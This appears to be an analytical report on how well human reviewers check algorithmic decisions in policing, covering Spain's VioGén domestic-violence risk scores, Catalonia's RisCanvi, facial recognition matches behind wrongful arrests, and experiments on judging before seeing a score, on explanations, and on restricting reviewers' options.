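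The restriction is reasonable because a wrong reduction can leave a woman without protection, while a wrong increase mainly takes up police time, though that may leave less time to protect another woman. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low and officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, lowered it to "not appreciated" without further inquiries. In September 2020 a court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her properly.

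This is probably the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband stabbed her to death in 2016, about a month after she went to the police. The New York Times reports that VioGén gave her a negligible score, that a judge cited the score when he refused a restraining order, and that her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. If the cases are the same, the software rated her risk too low and the officers lowered the rating further. Critics of automatic acceptance want officers to depart from the score, but here doing so made the error worse.

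Officers can also influence the result without overruling it, because they fill in the form. An officer who expects a score she considers too low could mark a doubtful indicator as present, and VioGén might then produce the level she wanted. The log would record that she agreed with the software, even though her own answer had produced that level. She could also get a lower level this way, despite the ban on reductions. The agreement rate therefore does not capture all of the officers' influence.

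### Killings after a low score

Between 2007 and the 2024 investigation, partners or former partners killed 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their scores, so The New York Times used reports by a judicial agency that gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of those women, 55 (56%) had a negligible or low score.

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, gives this as 55 of 247, or only 22%. The correct denominator is 98, because using 247 assumes that all the women with unknown scores were at medium risk or above.

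Even the correct figure is easy to misread. In 2024, about 83% of active cases had a negligible or low score. If that share had applied throughout, women in this group would have accounted for 56% of the killings, and the other 17% of women for 44%. A woman with a higher score would then have been nearly four times as likely to be killed, despite receiving more protection. The score would therefore be informative about homicide, even though more than half the deaths would be among women with negligible or low scores.

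The calculation is rough, because the reports on the 98 women came out between 2010 and 2022 and the distribution of scores changed over that time. Older evidence is less favourable. AlgorithmWatch describes a leaked document showing that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor had been rated as low or "non-specific" risk. At the end of 2015, 94% of active cases were in the two lowest groups, so we would expect about 14 of the 15 deaths to fall there if the score were unrelated to homicide, though with so few deaths the match could easily be chance.

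Repeat violence is much more common than homicide. According to the ministry, about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk have reported being harmed again. The women in these two groups who reported further harm make up between 7% and 12% of everyone assessed. If officers change only 5% of scores, they could not have raised the scores of all these women, even if every change had raised one of them. The original scores were not necessarily wrong, since "low" may be meant to include a 14% chance of further violence. But a woman given a low score may reasonably think her risk is smaller than that.

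Three-quarters of the 990 women killed by partners or former partners since 2007 had no VioGén score for an officer to review, because nobody had reported the man to the police.

### The case for VioGén and the case against

The ministry points out that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed after an assessment, and that such rare events are hard to predict. Some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner.

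The H scale shows how many false alarms a rare outcome like homicide can produce. In its developers' study, the scale flagged 84% of homicide cases and correctly cleared 60% of the others. Of the cases it flagged, 19% were homicides, but killings were far more common in that sample than in ordinary police work. If 0.03% of women are killed, the scale would be right about one in 1,600 of the women it flags. If an officer raised every flagged case to extreme risk, there would soon be too few police to protect all the women.

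The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped. But courts, laws and women's willingness to report violence also changed over those years. Eticas acknowledges that researchers could not ethically leave a control group unprotected. Without one, it is difficult to separate the score's effect from that of the patrols and court orders, and harder still to identify what officers contributed by reviewing the score.

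The alternative to VioGén would arguably be worse. Before it was introduced, a woman's protection depended largely on the experience of whichever officer she met. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised the project, says the software can help a young officer recognise danger. Francisco Javier Curto, a Guardia Civil commander in Seville whose teams receive about 20 new cases a day, calls it "effective but not perfect" and says it needs close oversight.

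Critics doubt that the police can provide that oversight. Eticas reports that about 27,000 officers worked on VioGén cases but only 2,000 specialised in gender violence. It also interviewed 31 women who had gone through the process, and over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some were in shock when they answered it, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third never learned their score, so they could not have told the officer that it seemed wrong. Eticas found the women through a survivors' foundation and accepts that they do not represent all victims.

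Eticas's statistical criticism of VioGén is weaker. It says that women without children who were later killed had systematically received lower scores than mothers, but it had no scores for these women. Instead, it counted a woman as a "false negative" if she had reported violence and received no protection order, which a judge decides. By this measure, the authorities had recognised the danger to 48 of 100 mothers but only 6 of 21 women without children. With so few women, the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

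### What VioGén 2 changed

VioGén 2 took effect on 30 June 2025. It no longer allows a woman to be classed as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officials expect the extra information to make predictions more accurate. Some women also receive personalised protection plans, although the police had been drawing up personal safety plans since 2016.

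Removing the lowest category addresses a long-standing objection from victims' organisations, which argue that going to the police is itself dangerous because the man may see it as a challenge. In 2021 almost half of active cases were in that category. If similar cases now count as low risk and the old measures still apply, these women will at least get regular contact with the police, even if no officer notices a mistake in the score.

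It also makes the old and new override rates hard to compare. Officers no longer need to raise a score from "not appreciated" to "low", so overrides could become rarer even if officers check just as carefully.

The officer's role seems to have changed less. The order sets four objectives, including better alerts to judges about the most dangerous cases and clearer rules on when to close a case. None of them concerns the officer's power to change a score. The order's data protection clause requires everyone with access to the data to complete training, with proof that they passed, but an officer could learn who may see a file and still be unable to tell that its score is too low.

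Sanz Gallardo argues that the reform gives officers more scope to judge each case fully. The longer interview may help them do so, if they have time for it. But for how often officers overrule the software, she still relies on the 95% figure that Eticas took from the 2014 thesis, and that figure cannot show whether the reform has made a difference.

### Prisons in Catalonia and suspects in Durham

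Catalonia uses a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The software shows its assessment, and an official presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which simulates this arrangement, cites research showing that officials agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time. It also cites a finding that 18% of prisoners rated as high risk went on to reoffend (the program's positive predictive value). Officials do not see this figure when they use the program.

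The 96.8% covers all ratings and the 18% only the high ones, so together they don't show that officials are approving a tool that is usually wrong. If RisCanvi rated 100 out of 1,000 prisoners as high risk, officials could accept the other 900 ratings, change 32 of the high ones, and still agree 96.8% of the time. They would then be changing about a third of the ratings most likely to keep somebody in prison. They could also reach 96.8% without changing any high ratings. Only separate figures for each risk level would show which case is closer to what officials do.

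If 18% of prisoners rated high risk reoffend but only 5% of the others do, the high-risk group is more than three times as likely to reoffend, and an official could sensibly confirm a high rating. But she might read "high" as "will probably reoffend", which is wrong for more than four in five of the prisoners rated high risk. Showing her the 18% figure would let her agree with the rating without misunderstanding it.

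The only evidence on Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is the EDPS's remark that officers frequently followed it. The remark includes no number and no record of which ratings were wrong, so it supports even fewer conclusions than the Spanish figures do.

### Four reasons to agree

Officers may agree with a score because they defer to the software, because the score is good, because they have no information beyond what the software uses, or because disagreeing would cause them trouble. Each of these would produce a high agreement rate, and more than one may apply in the same police station.

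VioGén predicts repeat violence clearly better than guesswork. In a 2017 study by its developers, it scored between 0.658 and 0.8 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is therefore reasonable for officers to agree with some of its scores, but it still makes many errors that they could find.

The case of Lobna Hemid shows how an officer and the software can lack the same information. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police accepted a low risk score, and seven weeks later he killed her. She had been tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble, told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. An officer who carefully checked the score against the form might have found nothing wrong, because the form was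 incomplete.

Workload can put pressure on officers to leave a low score unchanged, because raising it to medium commits the police to patrols. A police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. A 2020 study cited by Eticas found that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. They may have had less time to think about the score, or they may have thought it was too low but known that nobody was free to patrol.

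Different records would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Deference | Officers who rate the risk before seeing the score often move to the software's level afterwards, and independent reviewers find that their first rating was better |
| A good score | Reviewers with fuller files, who have not seen the score, reach the same level in most cases |
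| Shared information | Reviewers agree with the score when they read the same form, but not after new interviews with the woman and witnesses |
| Pressure not to deviate | Officers still think privately that the score is too low, and overrides become rarer when caseloads rise or under particular supervisors |

Patrols may prevent the violence that a score predicted, so reviewers would need to judge each case by what the police could have known on the day of the interview.

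The ministry could learn a good deal about overrides from records it probably already has. If officers changed even 5% of the 7.1 million assessments, there should be about 350,000 overrides, many with written reasons. The ministry could count how many raised the assessed risk, compare police stations, and check whether overrides were more common just below a threshold, where a small piece of extra information should matter most. It could also check how often officers went back and changed an answer on the form before accepting the result.

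Officers' reasons for leaving a score unchanged would also be useful. Eticas recommends that officers justify the final level whether or not they change it, though officers with 100 cases each might soon start pasting in the same justification.

To find out about pressure, the ministry would also have to ask the officers. It has already run an anonymous national survey asking them how useful the protective measures attached to each score were. About 90% of respondents rated the measures as moderately or highly useful, but only 2% of the officers with access to VioGén took part. A new survey could ask whether officers feel free to raise a score and what happens at their station when they do.

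## When do human checks of facial recognition matches fail?

An officer can check a face match more easily than a VioGén score, because the match is already right or wrong when it appears and evidence often exists that could show which. If someone tried to cash a forged cheque at a known time, for example, police could look for evidence of whether the suspect was in the bank. Police have nevertheless arrested people without finding out that the match was wrong.

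The danger is greatest in retrospective searches, in which police try to identify someone in an existing picture. Officers on the High Street in Ilford could ask the person in front of them for a name, but in a retrospective search police may not speak to the suspect until after the arrest.

### From a picture to a suspect

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those of each stored face and calculates a similarity score. It then lists the most similar faces as candidates. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, British police search a national database of over 16.5 million facial records, about 1,000 times the size of the Ilford watchlist.

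A trained operator compares the probe with the candidates by eye. If one seems to show the same person, the operator passes the picture to the investigating officer, who should look at it again and consider it alongside the other evidence. The operator judges whether two pictures show the same person, and the investigator has to establish whether that person committed the crime, since a correct match may show only that they were a customer in the shop.

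A ranked list always has a top candidate, even if the offender is not in the database. The stored pictures show people the police have arrested, so a search for someone with no arrest record can produce only wrong candidates. A minimum score would remove some of them, but a close lookalike could still score above it.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* notes that police have compared crime scene pictures with photographs of previously arrested people for as long as photography has existed. An officer looking through an album of 300 local burglars is unlikely to find someone who merely looks like the suspect, but software that searches millions of faces will find such a person much more often.

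### Why a second look at the same faces adds little

Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the offender to fool a careful operator. If detectives already suspect a man because of his fingerprints, the chance that he also happens to be a lookalike is only one in a million. But a database of 16.5 million different people would contain about 16 lookalikes, and the software would put them near the top of the list. The operator is as skilled as before, but no longer sees the millions of faces that would be easy to reject.

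A second operator also has difficulty rejecting lookalikes. Suppose that after 1,000 searches, the first operator has confirmed 540 correct candidates and 40 lookalikes. The force could then ask a second operator to compare the same pictures, or ask an investigator to look for other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. In this example, both checks keep 95% of the correct matches. The second operator rejects only 10 of the 40 lookalikes, because all of them have already fooled a trained colleague, while the other evidence rules out 38.

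| Checks completed | Right person | Wrong person | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator only | 540 | 40 | 6.9% |
| First operator, then a second look at the same pictures | 513 | 30 | 5.5% |
| First operator, then independent evidence | 513 | 2 | 0.4% |

A further check multiplies the odds that a match is right by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of correct matches that pass the check and *b* is the share of wrong matches that pass it. In this example, the odds start at 13.5 to 1. The second operator multiplies them by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, and the independent evidence multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. These numbers are invented, but a second check of the same pictures will always be weak if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm an identification has this weakness if both only compare faces.

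Showing the candidate's photograph to a witness can fail in the same way. The software chose the candidate because he looks like the person in the searched image, so an honest witness who saw the offender may well pick him out. An investigator might count the identification as a second piece of evidence, although it mostly repeats the first.

A blurred probe image makes the software less reliable and hides small details, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, that the operator could have used to spot a false match.

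### What the inspectors found in England and Wales

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition on 11 November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches by UK police in the year to 31 March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. A search that returned five lookalikes would count the same as one that found the offender, so the 74% does not measure accuracy.

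The inspectors' most basic finding was that some investigators "didn't know" that the results were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The police could use the results to decide where to look, but they needed to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action such as an arrest.

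The division of work may encourage this mistake. An investigator who receives a picture that a trained operator has already confirmed could easily think the identity is settled. Drawing on German interviews, Brandner and Louban described a similar split between the people who understand the system and those who know the case.

Investigators did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate investigative action. Users also uploaded unsuitable probe images, including some that were blurred or showed several faces.

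Words like "some" and "a small number" do not give a failure rate, and forces may not be able to calculate one because, according to CaraComp, the police did not always log their use of the software. Even if officers acted too hastily on only one in 1,000 of the searches that returned a possible match, that would be about 216 searches a year.

The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs can therefore still appear as candidates. Even a careful comparison of the faces would not show an operator that a photograph should have been deleted.

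### Can people correct a biased search?

The authorities knew before the HMICFRS inspection that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A government page, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, states that "policing is confident" that existing training and procedures protect the public from this bias. The police had also reissued guidance reminding trained users of the manual safeguards, but the government still asked HMICFRS to inspect them.

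Asking for an inspection was sensible, because police leaders' confidence is no better as evidence than an individual officer's. The safeguards depend on investigators treating a match as a lead, and the inspectors found that some investigators did not know they had to. The safeguards were therefore less dependable than the statement suggested, though this does not show that they usually fail.

Even when operators follow the procedures, a human check can reduce the number of errors without distributing them more fairly. Suppose a search system wrongly puts forward 100 white people and 500 black people, and operators reject 90% of the wrong candidates in each group. The operators have prevented 540 mistakes, but 10 white people and 50 black people remain under suspicion, the same five-to-one ratio as before. To remove the imbalance, operators would have to catch a larger share of the errors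 that affect black people.

False matches can be far more common in some groups than in others. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, on the best-performing system as of March 2025. That system made 358 false matches among West African women older than 65 for every one it made among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The two groups differ widely in age and sex as well as origin, so the figure does not describe the typical gap between ethnic groups. It also does not measure the British police system.

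### More searches and more checking

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that HMICFRS had earlier told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition searches and not to close an investigation before comparing its images with the available databases. Police had carried out more than 250,000 searches in 2024.

This advice is compatible with the later criticism, since a force can search more often and also check the results properly. But detectives who search just before closing a case have few other leads, so a match is most welcome when independent evidence is hardest to find. Extra searches also produce more candidates, and the same number of investigators would have less time for each.

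Retrospective searches also seem to receive less care than live ones. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited five forces and found higher compliance rates for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One possible reason is that protesters and journalists can watch a camera van on a high street but not a search run at a desk.

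### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case.

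Osorio accuses Kilmer of relying solely on a facial recognition match. According to his complaint, Florence police policy treated matches only as investigative leads, which could not establish a suspect's identity on their own. The complaint alleges that Kilmer failed to "completely and adequately investigate or verify" who Osorio was. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He also invoked qualified immunity, a defence American officials can use against claims for damages, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

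In early November 2026, District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that qualified immunity did not protect Kilmer at this stage. Judges generally assume the facts in a complaint are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling does not establish what Kilmer did.

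| Point | Status after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Florence policy allowed matches only as leads | Alleged in the complaint |
| Kilmer relied on the match alone | Alleged, and he denies wrongdoing |
| An uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest | The judge's view of the law |
| A full account would have prevented the arrest warrant | The judge saw "good reason" to believe it |
| Kilmer has to pay damages | Undecided |

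The fourth point concerns another human reviewer, the official who approved the warrant. Meredith wrote that the police might not have obtained a warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Whoever decides on a warrant can formally refuse it, but usually knows only what the police put in the application. If a detective writes that he has identified the suspect but leaves out how, the reviewer has no reason to ask about lookalikes, so this one omission can make two human checks useless.

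Describing the match as a "conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime also overstates the software's role. A face search can show only that two faces are alike. Somebody in the police department had to decide that Osorio was the man with the cheque.

The policy may have had little practical force. Under the Kentucky League of Cities' (2025) model policy on facial recognition for local police, a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Florence's own rules may differ, but if they are similar, breaking them would not by itself entitle Osorio to compensation. That would help explain why the constitutional question matters so much to his case.

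### Suspects from somewhere else

Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over a facial recognition match. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court, an algorithm flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child under 12 at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. The complaint alleges that the police used an "error-prone" system in place of an investigation. It does not prove the plaintiff's claims.

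Both men allege that police treated a match as conclusive when they should have used it as a lead to investigate. Dillon's suit is aimed more at the institutions. It names the city of Jacksonville Beach, the sheriff of Jacksonville in his official capacity, and two other people, and it asks for a court order and a declaration of his rights. If a department routinely accepts unchecked matches, a case against one detective may compensate the victim without ending the practice.

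Distance also matters in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother whom police arrested on a warrant from Maryland, where she had never been. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, count her as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on a false match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also puts the number at over a dozen.

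A search that compares only faces will pick a lookalike hundreds of miles away as readily as one in the next street. A suspect's whereabouts are therefore an especially useful check, because the software has not used them. If the suspect lives far away, an investigator should ask for evidence that they made the journey, although the distance alone does not prove innocence.

The fourteen known cases cannot show how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests, because there is no reliable count of arrests that followed a search and suspects may never learn that the police used the technology. The known cases also tend to involve people who could prove they were elsewhere. Someone who was home alone a mile from the crime would find it harder to show that the match was wrong.

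### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Live facial recognition gives police a better chance to catch a mistake before an arrest, because officers can question the person first. In Britain, they must also establish reasonable grounds for an arrest, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

Bot Mutiny, citing police figures, reports that a five-month live trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

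Nine errors are about 0.00065% of all faces, but they could be as much as 7% of alerts if each arrest followed a separate correct alert and there were no other correct alerts.

Neither figure measures how well the human check worked. An officer may have dismissed all nine wrong alerts at the screen, or colleagues may have stopped nine innocent people in the street. With the same number of wrong alerts, the reviewers' correction rate would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second. Even nine successes out of nine would be weak evidence of skill, since reviewers who miss a third of wrong alerts would still catch nine in a row about once in 40 trials.

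The trial is therefore some evidence that the software made few false alerts under those conditions, but not that human review prevents wrongful arrests. It also provides little evidence about retrospective searches, in which the pictures may be much worse and the person is not there to answer questions.

### Not knowing, not checking and being misled

A reviewer can accept a wrong match because they did not know that it needed corroboration, knew but did not look for any, or looked carefully and were misled. The inspectors documented the first problem directly. They also found that investigators sometimes made too few enquiries, which could reflect either of the first two problems. So could Osorio's allegations, since the fact that a policy existed does not show that a detective had read it.

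An investigator who thinks a match is proof may feel completely in control. He is free to reject the match and could truthfully say that the decision to arrest is his, but he sees no reason to investigate further. In Ajzen's theory, the problem is his attitude towards checking, not his perceived control. A questionnaire about control would therefore miss it, but asking "Is a match enough to arrest someone?" would reveal it.

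A case in Reno, Nevada, may illustrate the second problem. Jason Killinger is suing over an arrest that followed a facial recognition match. His complaint states that the officer, Jager, took full responsibility in sworn testimony in January 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, which quotes the complaint, Jager testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. However, he may have learned of this requirement only after the arrest.

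Officers who know the rule but don't follow it could rate their control very differently. One who had plenty of time but didn't bother would accurately report high control, and her force would not learn from her answer that she had left that control unused. Another may have had 30 cases and no time to request bank records. He would accurately report low control, which would give his force a useful warning. Surveys of perceived control are most informative about officers like him.

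Failures are hardest to detect when the reviewer checks carefully and is still misled. An operator might spend 20 minutes comparing two faces, find that the nose, ears and hairline agree, and confirm the wrong man. He did not skip the check, and the two men really do look alike, so the error need not be automation bias. He can give specific reasons for his decision, and the effort may make him more confident that he would have noticed a mistake. If the suspect then pleads guilty or the case quietly ends, the operator may never find out that he was wrong.

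Reviewers can sincerely feel in control and be well informed about everything except how well they can tell lookalikes apart. More time with the photographs might help a little, but they would probably learn more from being tested on known lookalikes and shown their results. In the current case, someone still has to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

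## Which changes improve oversight, and which only change how it feels?

Regulators and researchers have proposed many ways to help reviewers but have tested few of them to see whether reviewers then correct more errors. Some of the changes they tested made people more trusting without improving their decisions. Another improved decisions but left people feeling they had less say and less responsibility.

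### Deciding before seeing the score

An officer who sees a score before judging a case can anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. Asking her to judge the case first should prevent this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with a simulation of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison software whose ratings officials almost always confirm.

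In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. An imaginary AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Everyone could choose low, medium or high. The table shows how many people were right in the third case, when the AI was wrong.

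| | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when giving their own judgement | 37% | 66% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

The gap in the first row is large, but the one in the second row could easily be due to chance. People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI contradict them. Of the 49 who had been right, at least 17 then gave up the right answer.

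Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer, so most of those who got the case wrong must have chosen "medium". An ordinary log would record that choice as an override, although they had not corrected the error.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's rating was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. But when participants confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, only 31% of those who judged first got all three cases with a wrong rating right, compared with 30% of the others.

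Agudo and colleagues also describe experiments with more encouraging results. In one, by Green and Chen, people made predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise their own, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first. The evidence on whether judging first improves final decisions is therefore mixed, and it comes from members of the public. It also does not show whether judging first makes people feel more in control.

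Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide first and using the AI for a second opinion, with an auditor or committee to settle disagreements. This would at least preserve the person's first judgement. A police force could lock the custody officer's initial rating and send the case to a sergeant whenever the software's rating differed. If that happened in 15% of 10,000 cases, the sergeant would have 1,500 files to read. The experiments did not test this arrangement.

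### Explanations that raise trust

An explanation should help a reviewer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this with the 12 retired Dutch officers mentioned earlier and 180 members of the public.

Participants chose where to send police patrols, using written notes from a fictional investigation. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Depending on their group, the assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. The explanations included the weight of each factor, the assistant's confidence and similar past cases. Participants had three minutes to choose in each of eight rounds.

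Officers who received both kinds of explanation trusted the assistant more, with an average rating of 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But their decisions were no better. Across all groups, officers chose the right place in about four of the eight rounds. The assistant was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so an officer who always followed the notes would have done slightly better.

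With about three officers in each group, one person's opinions could account for much of the difference in trust. An officer who thought using AI in predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong" was in the group without explanations. The larger study of the public found no effect on trust. Participants rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation, but no format helped them decide when to follow the assistant. Twelve people said that when an explanation was hard to understand, they accepted the assistant's answer.

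This fits the Dutch getaway experiment by Selten and colleagues, in which explanations had no detectable effect on trust. Explanations can also do harm. The EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that simple explanations can reduce overreliance when a task is difficult. The effect may depend on whether an explanation makes an error easier to check or only makes the answer sound reasonable.

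*Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the EU police agency Europol, warns that users may rely blindly on an output simply because it comes with an explanation.

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) proposes a model of appropriate reliance for law enforcement, meaning that officers neither stubbornly reject AI recommendations nor complacently accept them. In this model, an explanation is one of several influences on an officer, along with the task, individual characteristics and the organisation. Ideally, the explanation gives the officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check the recommendation.

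Cross-checking is a valuable addition because officers often cannot tell from the screen whether an output is right. If the software gives a husband's lack of violent history as one reason for rating a woman's risk as low, an officer can ask the neighbours whether he has been violent. A bar chart showing that his criminal record contributed 15% to the score gives the officer much less to investigate. The model can help a force decide what to examine, but it is not evidence that any particular explanation works.

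Asking officers which explanations they prefer will not show which ones improve oversight. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) reports that Dutch police employees who used a text classifier cared more about whether explanations were useful and usable than about whether they could understand them. A force should test explanations of wrong outputs as well as correct ones, because the most popular format could also make errors most convincing. Reading explanations also leaves officers less time for the case file.

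### Taking options away

Software can also prevent mistakes by removing some of a person's choices. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) and *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) report different results from the same online experiment on this approach.

The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Towards the end of each, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions on the screen, including flying higher and landing. For some groups, an AI had greyed out two, four or five of these actions. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that the researchers could ask everyone how responsible they felt.

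People with only one option saved more drones and decided faster, but they felt less autonomous, found the work less meaningful and felt less responsible for the final crash. People with four options rated their autonomy higher than people with one option did, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale after the first flight and about 0.9 points after the tenth.

Giving people two options instead of one was enough to restore their sense of autonomy and responsibility. Offering four or six made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. But in the first nine flights the second option always crashed the drone, so it only gave people a chance to get it wrong.

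Faas and colleagues warn that this may tempt designers to offer "pseudo-choices". A police supplier could add a plausible but useless alternative to an approval screen, and officers might feel much more responsible for decisions they could not improve. People with one option felt less responsible, and they may have been quite right, since they had almost no influence on what happened.

The experiment provides little evidence about correcting errors, because the AI never hid the right action in the first nine flights. If it had, participants could have refused all the remaining options, but that would not have saved the drone. Participants refused every option in fewer than 2% of all decisions. Restricting options can therefore be no safer than the system that chooses the restrictions.

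Among participants with at least two options, each extra point of perceived autonomy went with about five percentage points more correct choices. This could mean that feeling in control helped them choose well, but they may instead have felt autonomous because they were doing well. They learned after every flight whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two questions about autonomy asked whether they could prevent crashes independently.

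VioGén's ban on lowering a score is another such restriction. It prevents wrong reductions but leaves scores that are too high in place.

### Work that people can keep doing

A reviewer who is bored or unsure what her job is will probably miss things even if she has plenty of information. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people who had marked student work to oversee an AI doing the marking. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

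Most of them started marking every answer again, although they had been told to oversee the system. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had led them back into old habits. Some later proposed concentrating on unusual answers, borderline fails, or tests with no marks or full marks. Others preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun.

The participants wanted a clearer idea of their role, a better understanding of the AI, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues, and they designed screens to provide these. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark so that users would not feel they had to go through every mark. One of these groups also added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or creative answers. A different group wanted a penguin that would dance when a student did well.

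Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction to produce 12 points for designers to consider, such as giving people varied tasks and showing them what their corrections achieve. These could help people stay attentive for a whole shift, but Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of the designs helped people catch errors. The researchers also warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

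Some of the designs would also work poorly in policing. Checking a selection of marks may be reasonable, but when the law requires a person to review every passenger match or custody decision, an officer can't skip the ones the software is confident about. A supervisor who audits past decisions is freer to concentrate on borderline cases.

The participants' feelings also affected which errors they wanted to find. One felt bad about taking away marks that students had been given by mistake. Another looked for students who had wrongly failed, and found the work more satisfying. A custody officer might similarly be more eager to correct scores that are unfairly high than ones that are dangerously low. A force that makes the work more meaningful should therefore still measure both kinds of error.

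### Training, time and protection

The table covers the practical measures recommended by the EDPS that are most relevant to police reviewers, and a requirement to give reasons for agreement, which Eticas recommended for VioGén. The effects on perceived control are expectations, because the studies described here did not measure them.

| Measure | Evidence that it helps people correct errors | Expected effect on perceived control | Main cost |
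|---|---|---|---|
| Training with known errors | Some, from industrial process control | More accurate, and possibly lower | Preparing realistic faulty cases |
| More time per case | Indirect | Higher | Staff hours |
| Protection for officers who override | No direct test | Higher | Careless overrides may be harder to discipline |
| Written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | No direct test | Higher for overriding, if it no longer means extra work | Paperwork |
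| Independent second reviewer | Plausible, but depends on what the second person sees | Unclear | Up to twice the staff time |
| Audits of past decisions | No direct test | Depends on whether officers fear them | Expert time |

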